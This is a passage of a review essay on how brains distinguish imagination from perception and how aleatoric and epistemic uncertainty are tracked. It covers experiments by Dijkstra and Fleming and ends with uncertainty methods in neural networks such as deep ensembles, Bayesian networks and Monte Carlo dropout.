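The equal distributions are an assumption. Imagery is usually weaker than perception, but the two can overlap. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) describes errors in which healthy, awake people looking for a faint stimulus mistake an imagined signal for a real one.

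The monitor therefore needs some other variable that differs between perceiving and imagining. Voluntary control, one of Michel's other cues, distinguishes the two imperfectly. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) point out in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that some images come to mind uninvited, and that people also control perception when they direct their attention.

A hypothetical example shows how an imperfect control signal limits the monitor. Suppose the monitor has already ruled out noise, and images and perceptions are equally common. A control signal accompanies half of all images and, because of attention, a tenth of all perceptions. When the monitor detects a control signal, the probability of an image is 83% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)). When it detects none, the probability of a real stimulus is only 64% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)). If a control signal accompanied every image,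 its absence would mean that the stimulus was real.

Predictability is harder to use, because internal signals can be either more or less predictable than external ones. Michel says involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable. But Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022), in *Perceptual reality monitoring*, note that deliberate imagery is more predictable than perception in one respect, because the person chooses its content. They add that eye movements change the input from a real scene in a predictable way but have no such effect on imagined input. A monitor would have to track what a signal is predictable from, such as an intention, an eye movement or general knowledge of the world.

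### Five cases

The table lists the source of each of five experiences, along with the two kinds of uncertainty about what the experienced thing is. It counts ambiguity as aleatoric, as does *Certainly Uncertain* (2024), a collection of about 178,000 questions about pictures. The table also assumes that everything except the unknown object is of a familiar kind.

| Case | Aleatoric uncertainty about what it is | Epistemic uncertainty about what it is | Source | Correct verdict |
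|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous picture, seen clearly | High | Low | World | Real |
| An unknown object, seen clearly | Low | High | World | Real |
| A dim object in fog | High | Low | World | Real |
| A vivid daydream | Low | Low | Inside | Not real |
| A confident hallucination | Low | Low | Inside | Not real |

A monitor that rejected everything with high aleatoric uncertainty would be right only about the unknown object. One that rejected everything with high epistemic uncertainty would be right only about the ambiguous picture and the fog. One that rejected a signal when either kind was high would get all five cases wrong. These cases show that neither quantity, nor the two together, is a test of reality, but they can't show how often a monitor would fail in everyday life, because they were selected to separate the two quantities.

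The signal-to-noise ratio works better because it concerns whether there is a signal, not what the signal represents. A sharp drawing of a Necker cube produces strong activity even though nobody can say which cube it shows, and so does an okapi in daylight. The object in fog is a borderline case, since its signal may be too weak to distinguish from noise, and a careful monitor might leave it unclassified. But a strong enough daydream or hallucination would still pass this test.

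Checking for voluntary control would help with the daydream if the person is steering it, and less if it drifts. It would not help with the hallucination, because people don't produce hallucinations at will. Checking whether the image shifts properly with eye movements might help with the hallucination. In PRM, the monitor has already wrongly accepted a hallucination, so the question is what further information could have prevented the mistake.

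### Is the noise level enough?

The theory is compatible with four views of what the monitor estimates: noise only, missing knowledge only, both, or neither, because it infers the source instead. Phillips and Brown complain that Lau says little about how the monitor computes its output, beyond a broad analogy with generative adversarial networks, and little about what it tags, which could be anything from single cells to a whole level of processing.

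The model closest to "noise only" is the higher-order state space theory, which Fleming (2020) proposed in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* to explain how people decide to report "I am aware of X". The model's lower level represents what might be there, for example a pattern tilted left or right. Its upper level, the awareness state, represents only how probable it is that anything is there. To calculate this probability, the model adds up the support for every possible content and compares the total with the support for nothing being there.

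In one of Fleming's simulations, the input consists of two features, each with a noise level of 1. When nothing is shown, both features average 0.5, and each pattern raises one of them to 1.5. Suppose both features measure 1.5, and a pattern was as likely as no pattern beforehand. The probability that something is there is then 62%, but the left and right patterns are equally likely. The model can therefore favor the presence of a pattern without favoring either one, as the ambiguous picture requires. If the features instead measure 1 and −0.5, the probability that something is there is only 38%, so the model would report "unseen", but if there is a pattern, its best guess about which one has an 82% chance of being right.

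The two levels are also asymmetric, because "present" covers a huge number of possible contents and "absent" covers only one, so deciding that something is there changes more beliefs at the lower level than deciding that nothing is. Fleming suggests that this explains why activity surges across the brain when people report seeing a stimulus. At the upper level, presence and absence should cause changes of about the same size. In an experiment by Merten and Nieder that Fleming cites, monkeys reported whether a faint shape was present, and separate groups of prefrontal cells signalled "seen" and "unseen" with similar strength and timing. This is decent evidence that the brain actively represents absence, but it doesn't show how the monitor would treat an imagined shape.

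Fleming's simulations use a fixed noise level, but Fleming writes that a real system would have to estimate it. In Fleming's thought experiment, two people sit in a dark room, one with eyes open and one with eyes closed. Both are told that there may have been a faint flash, and their visual areas are in exactly the same state. The person whose eyes were closed can be sure of having seen nothing, because signals from the body show that vision could not have delivered anything useful. The awareness state may therefore need a second dimension to represent whether anything could be seen, in addition to whether something is seen. Michel doesn't hold the "noise only" view either, since Michel's list also includes control and predictability. That view is best understood as a reading of Fleming's simulations and of Michel's main cue taken alone.

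Someone who did hold this view could reply that imagery is rarely vivid enough to cause the problem. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming give an anatomical reason. Signals from the eye make cells further along the visual pathway fire, while the feedback connections that imagery depends on mostly adjust firing already under way. Feedback also starts in areas that represent space coarsely, so imagined pictures lack detail. If imagined faces produced an average activity of 1 instead of 2, an activity of 2 would favour a real face over an imagined one by 7.4 to 1 with s = 0.5, but by only 1.13 to 1 with s = 2. On this assumption, strength helps to identify the source, but it helps less as the noise increases.

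But Dijkstra and colleagues also describe people with hyperphantasia, who experience their imagery as imagined even though it is extremely strong. Other people see something very faint and correctly take it to be real. A monitor that used only strength and noise would get both cases wrong, so the reply works for typical imagery at most.

Phillips and Brown raise a different problem. Animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have sensory areas as noisy as human ones, yet they cope. If another mechanism filters their noise, does it also produce consciousness, and why do humans need a special one? This is a harder problem for the view that the monitor only filters noise than for the view that it identifies sources. An animal that never imagines anything would have no use for a monitor that identifies sources, so a defender of PRM could say that such animals filter noise without monitoring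 reality. The defender would then have to give up the "noise only" view of the monitor.

### What missing knowledge adds

Someone with an engineering background could read HOT-2 as requiring the monitor to track only missing knowledge, because engineers usually treat epistemic uncertainty as the warning that an input lies outside what a model has learned. None of these authors holds that view, but the worst errors above support it, since they came from ignorance. The monitor that accepted 26% of noise did so because it had the wrong value for s. With the right value, it would have required an activity of 5.39 and accepted only 0.4%.

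A monitor can have a perfect estimate of its noise and still be unable to tell whether a given activity is signal or noise. With s = 2, an activity of 1.5 leaves a 44% chance that no face is there, and no amount of learning changes that. The unknown object poses the opposite problem, because it is real even though the system has learned too little about it. Taking the relevant missing knowledge to be about the source, not the object, avoids both objections. But the monitor would then be inferring the source, and "missing knowledge" would only mean that it had not yet done so.

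For "both", the nearest thing to a published proposal is Peters and Azimi Asrari's account of how brains represent their own uncertainty. They suggest that the brain combines a momentary estimate of how noisy a first-order representation is with an expectation, learned from experience, of how noisy such representations tend to be. In symbols,

p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty).

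This is Bayes' rule applied to the noise rather than to the world. The monitor that began with 50% on each of two noise levels did something similar. The activity of 1.5 slightly favoured the quiet system, so the monitor ended with 59% on the quiet system and 41% on the noisy one. Peters and Azimi Asrari don't use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", so it is an interpretation to say that, in their view, a monitor must track both. The estimated noise corresponds roughly to the aleatoric part, and the spread of the combined result to the epistemic part.

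They argue that some such expectation is necessary even if the brain doesn't follow Bayes' rule, because an estimate of noise means little unless the system can tell whether it is large or small compared with what it normally encounters. This is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that the monitor represents uncertainty about the noise. A single stored average would also serve as a benchmark, and Michel suggests that the monitor may use averages this way. The disagreement could be tested, at least in principle, with an unexpectedly strong signal. If the monitor stores one value, its confidence should increase as activity rises. If it represents uncertainty about the noise, its confidence may fall, as in the example above.

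Even tracking both quantities would not solve the problem of the daydream. Peters and Azimi Asrari's proposal is about how the brain estimates uncertainty, and they don't present it as a complete account of how the monitor reaches a decision.

### Inferring the source

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea argue that the monitor must infer where a signal came from. Somebody who wants to know whether a couch will fit through a door can imagine turning it, but this works only if the imagined couch behaves like a real one. A separate system for such simulations would have to duplicate everything perception has learned. Copying only the current image wouldn't be enough, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, but its activity then no longer reveals whether the couch is real or imagined.

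Dijkstra and colleagues find no simple marker that separates imagination from perception. Rich detail suggests perception, because imagination often leaves out details such as the colour of the couch. But some tasks require detailed imagination. For example, a person who has had food poisoning may have to imagine precisely how the meal looked and tasted to avoid similar food. Voluntary control is not a reliable marker either, given the exceptions already mentioned. They conclude that the monitor has to combine several graded cues in a way that can change with the task.

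According to the source-monitoring framework for memory, which *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises, memories carry no label that shows their origin, so people infer it from perceptual detail, context and traces of the mental work that produced the memory. Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* similarly gives an important role in learning and inference to a mechanism that distinguishes reality from imagination.

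This view handles the five cases best, because source is the column in the table that always matches the correct verdict. That is partly a matter of definition, since "real" in the table means that the signal came from the world. The view also explains less than it seems to about how the monitor could identify the source. Internal noise is one possible source, and the monitor would recognise it by comparing the signal with the expected level of noise. Detail and control are also noisy cues, and the monitor has to know how noisy they are to weight them correctly. "Neither" is therefore the right answer about what the monitor has to infer, but the monitor still needs to know both uncertainties to infer it.

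The harder objection concerns the word "reliable" in HOT-2. The signal from a face seen in thick fog may come from the world and still be too distorted to believe, yet a monitor that judged only the source would accept it. Michel's wording covers both source and distortion, since the monitor's output includes how reliably a signal represents the present world, but neither of his two sample verdicts gives a degree of reliability. Judging the source is enough if HOT-2 requires only verdicts like these, but if it requires a degree of reliability for signals that do come from outside, the monitor must also estimate how much noise they picked up on the way.

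## What do people track when they tell perception from imagination?

A reality monitor has to infer where a signal came from, but people may make this inference less carefully than the task seems to require. Psychologists can test this by having people see and imagine the same thing at once. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects onto it. None of them noticed the pictures. They seemed to discount anything that matched what they were trying to imagine.

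Later experiments found weaker effects and eventually an opposite effect. One possible reason is that modern experiments repeat the same trial many times. Once people realise that a real picture might appear, they start looking for it.

### One trial per person

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by asking each person about reality only once. Online participants imagined a tilted striped pattern while watching flickering visual noise, then rated how vivid their image was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real pattern gradually appeared in the noise until it was just about visible. Its tilt either matched the imagined one or was perpendicular to it. The researchers then asked whether there had been a pattern on the screen. They recruited 400 people and analysed data from 272, excluding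 the others mainly because many of them could hardly tell the two tilts apart at that contrast.

The experiment compared three accounts of how people make this judgement. Let V be the strength of the imagined signal and X the strength of the signal from the screen. In each account, a person answers "real" if a combined value exceeds a threshold, which the simulations set at 2.5. The table omits a weighting factor and uses the example values V = 2 and X = 1.

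| Account | Value compared with the threshold | Example | Effect of imagining the same tilt | Who reports more vivid imagery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signals stay separate | X | 1 | None | No difference |
| People discount what they imagine | X − V | −1 | Fewer "real" answers | People who answer "imagined" |
| The signals add up | X + V | 3 | More "real" answers | People who answer "real" |

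The results fit the third account. People judged the pattern real 41% of the time when it matched what they were imagining and 25% of the time when it didn't. Among those who saw a matching pattern, the ones who called it real also rated their own imagery as more vivid (3.12 against 2.16), which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

People might have mistakenly rated the vividness of the pattern on the screen. To check this, Dijkstra and Fleming repeated the experiment with 339 people without ever showing a pattern. About 40 of them reported one anyway, and their vividness ratings were again higher than the others', at 2.80 against 2.29.

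These people were imagining on purpose, as instructed, so a signal of voluntary control was available to them, but they still made the mistake. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people automatically subtract whatever they intended to imagine, at least when the real pattern is very faint. Control could still matter in other cases, and Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea treat it as an open question when people use it as a cue and how it combines with the richness of an image.

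A single threshold that everyone shares does not easily explain one of the results. In the experiment without a pattern, people who reported one had more vivid imagery on earlier trials (2.78 against 2.24), as expected if stronger imagery crosses the threshold more often. But when there was a real, matching pattern, the people who wrongly dismissed it as imagined also had more vivid imagery on earlier trials (2.48 against 2.11). If the signals simply add up, vivid imagery should have made them more likely to accept the pattern as real.

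Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to put the threshold in the right place. Someone whose images are always strong may have learned to need stronger evidence before accepting anything as real. The difference in the experiment with a real pattern was only just statistically significant, so it can't support much. But if the threshold does depend on experience, missing knowledge could affect the judgement, since a person might be wrong about how strong their imagery usually is. The threshold may also depend on the situation. Hardly anybody in Perky's time expected a hidden projector, so the participants may have needed very strong evidence before they believed in one.

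The idea that vividness separates perception from imagination goes back at least to David Hume in 1739. *Imagery* (2026), a review of how mental images interact with vision, argues that vividness can't be the only criterion, since people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move an image around at will. It therefore uses "strength" for a mixture of vividness, plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps tell the two apart. This mixture is probably closer to what people use in everyday life, but it isn't a single quantity. Dijkstra and Fleming's striped patterns were all equally plausible, so their experiment couldn't have revealed whether people use plausibility.

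The study also could not show whether people take noise into account. It used the same contrast throughout, and its model gives both signals a fixed amount of noise. People would have behaved the same way if they had compared signal strength with a threshold without estimating any uncertainty.

### Where the signals meet

If people add imagined and real signals together, some part of the brain should respond to the total. Dijkstra and Fleming looked for such a region in existing brain scans of 35 people, who had rated how clearly they saw briefly shown pictures and how vividly they imagined them. Activity in three frontal regions rose or fell with both ratings. A program trained to tell high from low ratings in one task could also do so in the other, but with only 52–53% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Overall activity in the early visual cortex followed neither rating.

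Dijkstra, von Rein, Kok and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, found a better candidate in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain involved in the middle stages of visual processing. Activity there reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and its variation from trial to trial predicted when people would confuse the two. Dijkstra told *Scientific American* that the most surprising result was that this activity predicts whether people think something is real even when they are only imagining it. A network in the front of the brain instead encoded a binary judgement of whether something was real.

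PRM describes roughly this arrangement, with a graded signal in visual cortex and a yes-or-no verdict further forward. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), a commentary on the study, describes higher brain regions as monitoring the fusiform signals. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a frontal region that only prepared the person's answer would also show a binary code. The trial-by-trial predictions are also correlations. To show that the fusiform signal causes the judgement, researchers would have to change the activity there and see whether people's answers changed.

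The result also doesn't settle the choice between PRM, which proposes a dedicated signal for whether something is real, and Fleming's higher-order state space theory, in which the judgment depends mostly on vividness. Supporters of both theories have joined an adversarial collaboration, a project in which rivals design tests together. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) report a first step in *How does your brain know what’s real?*. They took two public collections of scans of people seeing and imagining objects, and used a statistical method to align the two sets of activity patterns.

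They looked for regions where this shift made the patterns much more alike but didn't make the object any easier to identify. The patterns in such a region would differ between seeing and imagining, whatever the object was. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. However, seen objects are usually more vivid than imagined ones, so these regions might respond to vividness. The collaboration still has to test whether there is a reality signal independent of vividness.

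### Does confidence catch the mistake?

A person could mistake an imagined pattern for a real one and still suspect the mistake. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate because their eyesight is failing, generally know that what they see isn't there. If people without the syndrome had similar insight, they might report that there was a pattern but give a low confidence rating. Researchers could then use confidence to measure reality monitoring.

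Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming tested this with 102 people, and again with 111. Each person did 12 blocks of 24 trials, looking for a faint pattern that was there half the time. In some blocks they also imagined the same pattern, in others a perpendicular one, and in others nothing. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider.

Imagining the pattern they were trying to detect made people more likely to say they saw it, but no better or worse at detecting it. The effect was modest. A person with the average scores from the second experiment would report a pattern in about 74% of trials that had one, up from 70%, and in about 13% of trials that had none, up from 11%.

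People who knew about this bias should trust their "yes" answers less while imagining the pattern, and their "no" answers more, but participants didn't do this. In the second experiment, their average confidence in "yes" answers rose from 51.2 to 53.9. In the first, the ratings changed in the same direction, but the effect wasn't significant.

The researchers fitted a model that estimates the boundary between "yes" and "no" and two other cutoffs, one for a confident "yes" and one for a confident "no". If people understood that imagery was making them readier to say "yes", these two cutoffs should have stayed in place when the yes/no boundary moved. In a simulation of people with full insight, the cutoff for a confident "yes" ended up 0.4 units further from the boundary than the cutoff for a confident "no". The real data gave estimates of −0.07 and −0.14 for this difference, with upper 95%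 limits of 0.22 and 0.15. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with full insight, though people might still have had a little.

In these experiments, people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well with imagery as without. But it didn't correct for imagery, because people based their confidence on evidence that already included the imagined pattern. This is a serious problem for using confidence as a stand-in for reality monitoring. A vivid image adds to the evidence that something is there, and this added evidence both causes the mistake and raises confidence.

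When the researchers asked afterwards, many people knew about the effect. On a scale where 50 meant that imagining the same pattern had made no difference and 100 meant that it had made them much more likely to report one, the average answer was 68. But people who believed in a larger effect hadn't shown a noticeably larger one, and their beliefs had no clear relation to their confidence ratings, so they may have worked out the answer from general knowledge about imagination. The wording of the main question may also matter, since people could take "was there a grating on the screen?" to be about what they saw or what they believed. In an earlier study of a visual illusion, which Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming discuss, people who knew how the illusion worked could correct for it when asked for their beliefs, and their confidence followed whichever judgement they were making.

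### What people expect their own noise to be

The imagery experiments are about strength. To find out whether people also track uncertainty, researchers have to study how people judge the noise in their own perception. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain combines a current estimate of that noise with a learned expectation. If they are right, people's sense of uncertainty consists of the estimate, the expectation, and the combined result, but a confidence rating reflects only the combined result.

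In the signal detection example, when the face cells' noise level is 2, a person's best guesses are right 69% of the time. Suppose the person correctly estimates the noise at 2 but has learned to expect 1. If they trust both figures equally, they will settle on 1.5, expect to be right 75% of the time, and be overconfident. If they have learned to expect 3 instead, they will settle on 2.5, expect to be right only 66% of the time, and be underconfident. In both cases the error comes from what they have learned, since their current estimate is correct.

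Researchers have tried to measure each part separately, with limited success. One method uses brain scans to estimate the uncertainty in people's visual cortex while they judge the tilt of a pattern. When this uncertainty is higher, their answers vary more. The method's developers concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari disagree, because a noisier signal would make answers more variable even if the person did not know how noisy it was.

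To study the learned expectation, Peters and Azimi Asrari turned to experiments in which people learn to control their own brain activity. A person in a scanner sees a disc that grows as their activity gets closer to a target pattern, but nobody tells them what the target is. Peters and Azimi Asrari suggest that people do this by learning what the noise in their own activity is like and gradually reducing it. They used data from such an experiment to train an AI model that removes noise step by step. The noise distributions it learned helped explain why some people did better than others. This is encouraging for their account, but people might instead succeed by repeating whatever made the disc grow, which is how researchers had previously explained it.

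The best-known application of the account is to peripheral vision. People see much less precisely at the edge of the visual field than at the centre, yet the whole scene seems about equally clear. In 2022 Winter and Peters used computational models to test whether wrong expectations about noise could explain this. A simulated observer who expected the right amount of noise in both places showed no bias. Simple errors in the expected noise were enough to create a gap between how uncertain the observer felt and how uncertain its perception was, and attention could change the size of that gap. Wrong expectations could therefore produce the effect, but the simulations don't establish that people have them.

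Studies differ on whether people are overconfident in peripheral vision. In *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi, 2021), people judged the tilt of one pattern at the centre of vision and one in the periphery, then said which answer they trusted more. They trusted the peripheral answer too little. *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task* (Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi, 2025) found that people were overconfident when they had to recognise a beach, desert, forest or mountain, a task that suits peripheral vision better than judging fine detail. *Visual confidence accurately tracks increased internal noise in peripheral vision* (Li and Landy, 2025) reports that people's confidence correctly reflected the added noise in their peripheral vision.

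A single wrong belief about peripheral noise can't explain all three results. People might have a different expectation for each task, but that account would be hard to test unless researchers could measure the expectations independently. The more general claim that people can misjudge noise has better support. *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* describes an experiment that varied the strength and the reliability of visual evidence separately, and traces people's misplaced confidence to misperceiving the variance.

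A firm but wrong expectation is also a problem for any monitor that tracks epistemic uncertainty. The person who is sure that the noise is 1 would score low on a measure of doubt, even though they lack the relevant knowledge. Tracking epistemic uncertainty therefore helps only if the system can detect at least some of the gaps in its knowledge.

### Does the brain keep the two kinds apart?

Most research on this question comes from the study of learning. In 2005 Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses different chemicals to signal expected and unexpected uncertainty. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* defines expected uncertainty as the known unreliability of a cue, and unexpected uncertainty as the kind that arises when the situation itself may have changed.

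For example, suppose an arrow points to the side of a screen where a target will appear, and it is right 70% of the time. One wrong arrow is weak evidence that the rule has changed. But five wrong arrows in a row would have a probability of only 0.24% if the arrow were still right 70% of the time, compared with 17%, about 69 times higher, if its reliability had dropped to 30%. After such a run, the person should suspect that the rule has changed.

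*Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes Yu and Dayan's theory, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Both shift the balance between expectations and sensory input. If expectations have become unreliable, the brain should give more weight to the senses and learn faster. Consistent with this, *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* (2016) notes that both chemicals strengthen signals coming up from the senses relative to those coming down from higher brain areas.

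Expected uncertainty is close to aleatoric uncertainty, but unexpected uncertainty is not quite the same as epistemic uncertainty, because it concerns whether existing knowledge still applies, not how much knowledge there is. Researchers on learning call uncertainty from limited knowledge "estimation uncertainty". *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) illustrates it with a bakery's pastry that tastes slightly different each time. This variation is "risk", in the economist's sense of outcomes that vary. A customer who has eaten only a few of the pastries also has estimation uncertainty, because they don't know the average taste very well. Unexpected uncertainty arises if the bakery hires a new baker, since even a customer who has eaten a hundred pastries may no longer know what to expect.

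Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, studied all three kinds of uncertainty together in a gambling game. Players repeatedly chose one of six locations on a board, three blue and three red. Blue locations paid 1, 0 or −1 Swiss francs, and red ones paid 2, 0 or −2. Players didn't know the probabilities of these payoffs, which sometimes jumped to new values, more often for red locations than for blue.

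An ideal player should treat the same disappointing result differently depending on its cause. If it was just bad luck, the player should ignore it. If the player has hardly tried that location, the result should change their estimate a lot. If the probabilities have probably jumped, the player should discard most of what they had learned there. In a plain average, the eleventh result counts for only one eleventh of the estimate, but after a likely jump its weight should move toward one. A simpler learner, which psychologists call model-free, uses only the difference between each result and its prediction, regardless of the cause.

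When players knew how the game worked, a model that tracked all three uncertainties explained their choices better than the simpler model did. Players also appeared to avoid locations whose probabilities they were unsure of, which suggests that estimation uncertainty affected their choices separately. But the model's advantage depended on the instructions. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts repeated the game with some players who knew nothing about its structure and others who knew everything except that the probabilities could jump. The model that tracked all three uncertainties then did no better than the simpler one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that players had not noticed the jumps.

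The different uncertainties can look alike, which is part of the difficulty. A run of bad results could mean a risky location or a recent jump, and frequent jumps make the risk harder to estimate. Even the full model, following one player's choices, identified the riskier blue locations but not the riskier red ones.

Brain scans give some further support for separate signals. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* cites a study that linked unexpected uncertainty to a network that includes the posterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, and estimation uncertainty to another that includes the anterior cingulate cortex. The study also linked unexpected uncertainty to a spot in the brainstem that may be the locus coeruleus, the main source of the brain's noradrenaline. Ordinary scanning can't identify such a small spot with certainty, so the study is weaker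 evidence for Yu and Dayan's chemical theory than for the general idea that the brain separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

### From gambling to seeing

In all of these learning tasks, a player who chooses a location sees the payout a moment later and can compare it with what they expected. A reality monitor often gets no such feedback. For example, someone who briefly seems to see a face in a dark window often never finds out whether it was there. Players also estimate a fact about the world, how a board game pays out, while a reality monitor has to estimate how reliable one of the brain's own perceptual states is. A brain could estimate payouts well and still treat its own sensory noise as constant.

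*Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* describes expected uncertainty as an imprecise link between a hidden state of the world and what a person observes. Sensory noise is also such a link, so the brain could in principle handle both with similar mechanisms. A perceptual system that did so would detect when its cells had been unusually active for a while, infer that its excitability might have changed, and treat faint signals as less reliable.

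The false reports under high excitability suggest that people are poor at this. The players who weren't told about the jumps failed in a similar way, and people aren't told when the noise level in their perception changes either. Long experience might make up for the missing instructions, since people have had years to learn how their vision behaves and the players had one session. But the people in the imagery experiments had been told in which blocks to imagine the pattern, and many could say afterwards that imagining it had affected their answers, yet they didn't become less confident in those answers.

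## How do ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

A person can be sure of the wrong noise level and feel no doubt, and an ordinary neural network can fail in a similar way. Suppose a network trained to detect faces gives each picture a probability of showing one. If the probability is 0.5, the picture could be ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. The network could give 0.99 to a clear portrait, but also to an unfamiliar kind of object.

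The unjustified confidence comes partly from the last step of the calculation, as Gal and Ghahramani explain in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). The network computes a score, which can be any number, and the softmax function turns it into a probability. With two labels, a score of 1 becomes a probability of 0.73, and a score of 10 becomes 0.99995. Far from the training data, the network can produce a large score just by continuing a trend from familiar inputs, so the probability can be close to 1 without any evidence for it.

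Ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout all make several predictions for the same input, using different versions of a model that all fit the training data. If the predictions differ, the training data don't determine the answer, so engineers use the spread of the predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. They use the uncertainty within each prediction to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the versions.

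### A network that predicts its own noise

A classifier's probabilities already express some uncertainty, but a network that estimates a distance usually gives only one number. Kendall and Gal added a second output, so that their network predicted both a distance μ and a variance σ². During training, when the true distance is y, the network receives the penalty

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong distance but adds a penalty of its own. If the estimate is off by 3 metres, the total penalty is 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1 metre, 1.6 with 3 metres, and 2.3 with 10 metres. The penalty is therefore lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the typical error. The network learns which images are noisy from its own errors, without needing labels for noise.

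The extra output takes almost no computation, but it doesn't separate noise from other causes of error. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the network consistently overestimates the distance by half a metre. The variance that best fits its errors is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, a standard deviation of 0.51 metres, which is five times the real noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this kind of bias is epistemic uncertainty, because a better model would remove it, although standard methods count it as aleatoric.

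### Deep ensembles

The most direct way to get several versions of a model is to train it several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks. Each starts from different random weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and goes through the whole training set in a different random order. A classifier ensemble averages the five networks' probabilities. For distances, the total variance is the average of the predicted variances, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of the predicted distances, which is the epistemic part. If one network predicts 4 metres and another 6, each with a variance of 1, both parts are 1 and the total is 2.

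Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried to make the networks differ more by training each one on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing examples at random from the training set and putting each one back before the next draw. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results got worse. So the networks in a standard deep ensemble all learn from the same data and differ only because of chance during training.

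An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single network, although the networks can run side by side. Because of this, ensembles are usually small. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual size at five to ten networks and warn that an ensemble this small will miss unlikely but possible answers.

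When every network is trained on the same data, their spread also doesn't reflect how much their answers depend on that particular sample. With a different sample from the same source, all five networks might have given a different answer. Jiménez and colleagues measured this missing variation on an artificial problem where they could generate as much data as they liked. They trained 10 networks on each of 20 training sets and compared the variation across all 200 networks with the spread of one ordinary ensemble of 10. The ensemble captured only the variation due to random training. Ensembles trained on bootstrap samples also underestimated the full variation.

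The same problem showed how bias can reverse the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty. The curve that the networks had to learn swung rapidly up and down with almost no noise on the left, and was simple but noisy on the right. The ensemble failed to learn the left side, where its estimates should have been high for epistemic uncertainty and low for aleatoric. They were the opposite, because all the networks made much the same mistake. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

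### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The engineer chooses a prior, which says how plausible different weights are before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data:

p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The posterior is the probability of each setting of the network's weights, given the training data. Suppose there are only two possible settings, A and B, and they are equally plausible before training. If the training data are three times as probable under A, the posterior gives A 75% and B 25%. If A gives a new picture a 0.9 chance of showing a face and B gives it 0.1, the combined prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

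Bayesian inference is the most principled of the methods, but no computer can carry it out exactly for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. Each bell curve has a mean and a width, so there are twice as many values to learn. Gal and Ghahramani add that such networks take longer to train.

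Separate bell curves can also miss much of the uncertainty. If the data show only that two weights sum to 2, then 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0 all fit equally well. Wide, independent curves would also include 0 and 0, which doesn't fit. The method keeps both curves narrow to avoid such combinations, but this also excludes most of the combinations that fit.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network and measures how steeply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their best values. If the loss for one weight rises as ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value, the approximation gives that weight a variance of 1/h. The standard deviation is therefore 0.1 for a steep rise with h = 100 and 1 for a gentle rise with h = 1. For a million weights, the full table of these curvatures has a trillion entries, so engineers use simplified versions, such as one that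 ignores how the weights interact. Both the Laplace approximation and variational inference often describe only the region around one good solution, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach quite different solutions.

The Laplace approximation needs training data to measure the curvature, and developers of large language models seldom release theirs. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, tested the effect of using substitute data. They trained a small language model to sort messages from 20 newsgroups, then measured the curvature with messages on only one broad topic, such as computing or science. The uncertainty estimates were too low on whichever topic they had used, relative to the other topics, so the choice of substitute data can bias the estimates.

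### Monte Carlo dropout

Many engineers already train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same picture through the network many times. Each run uses a different selection of units, so the answers vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

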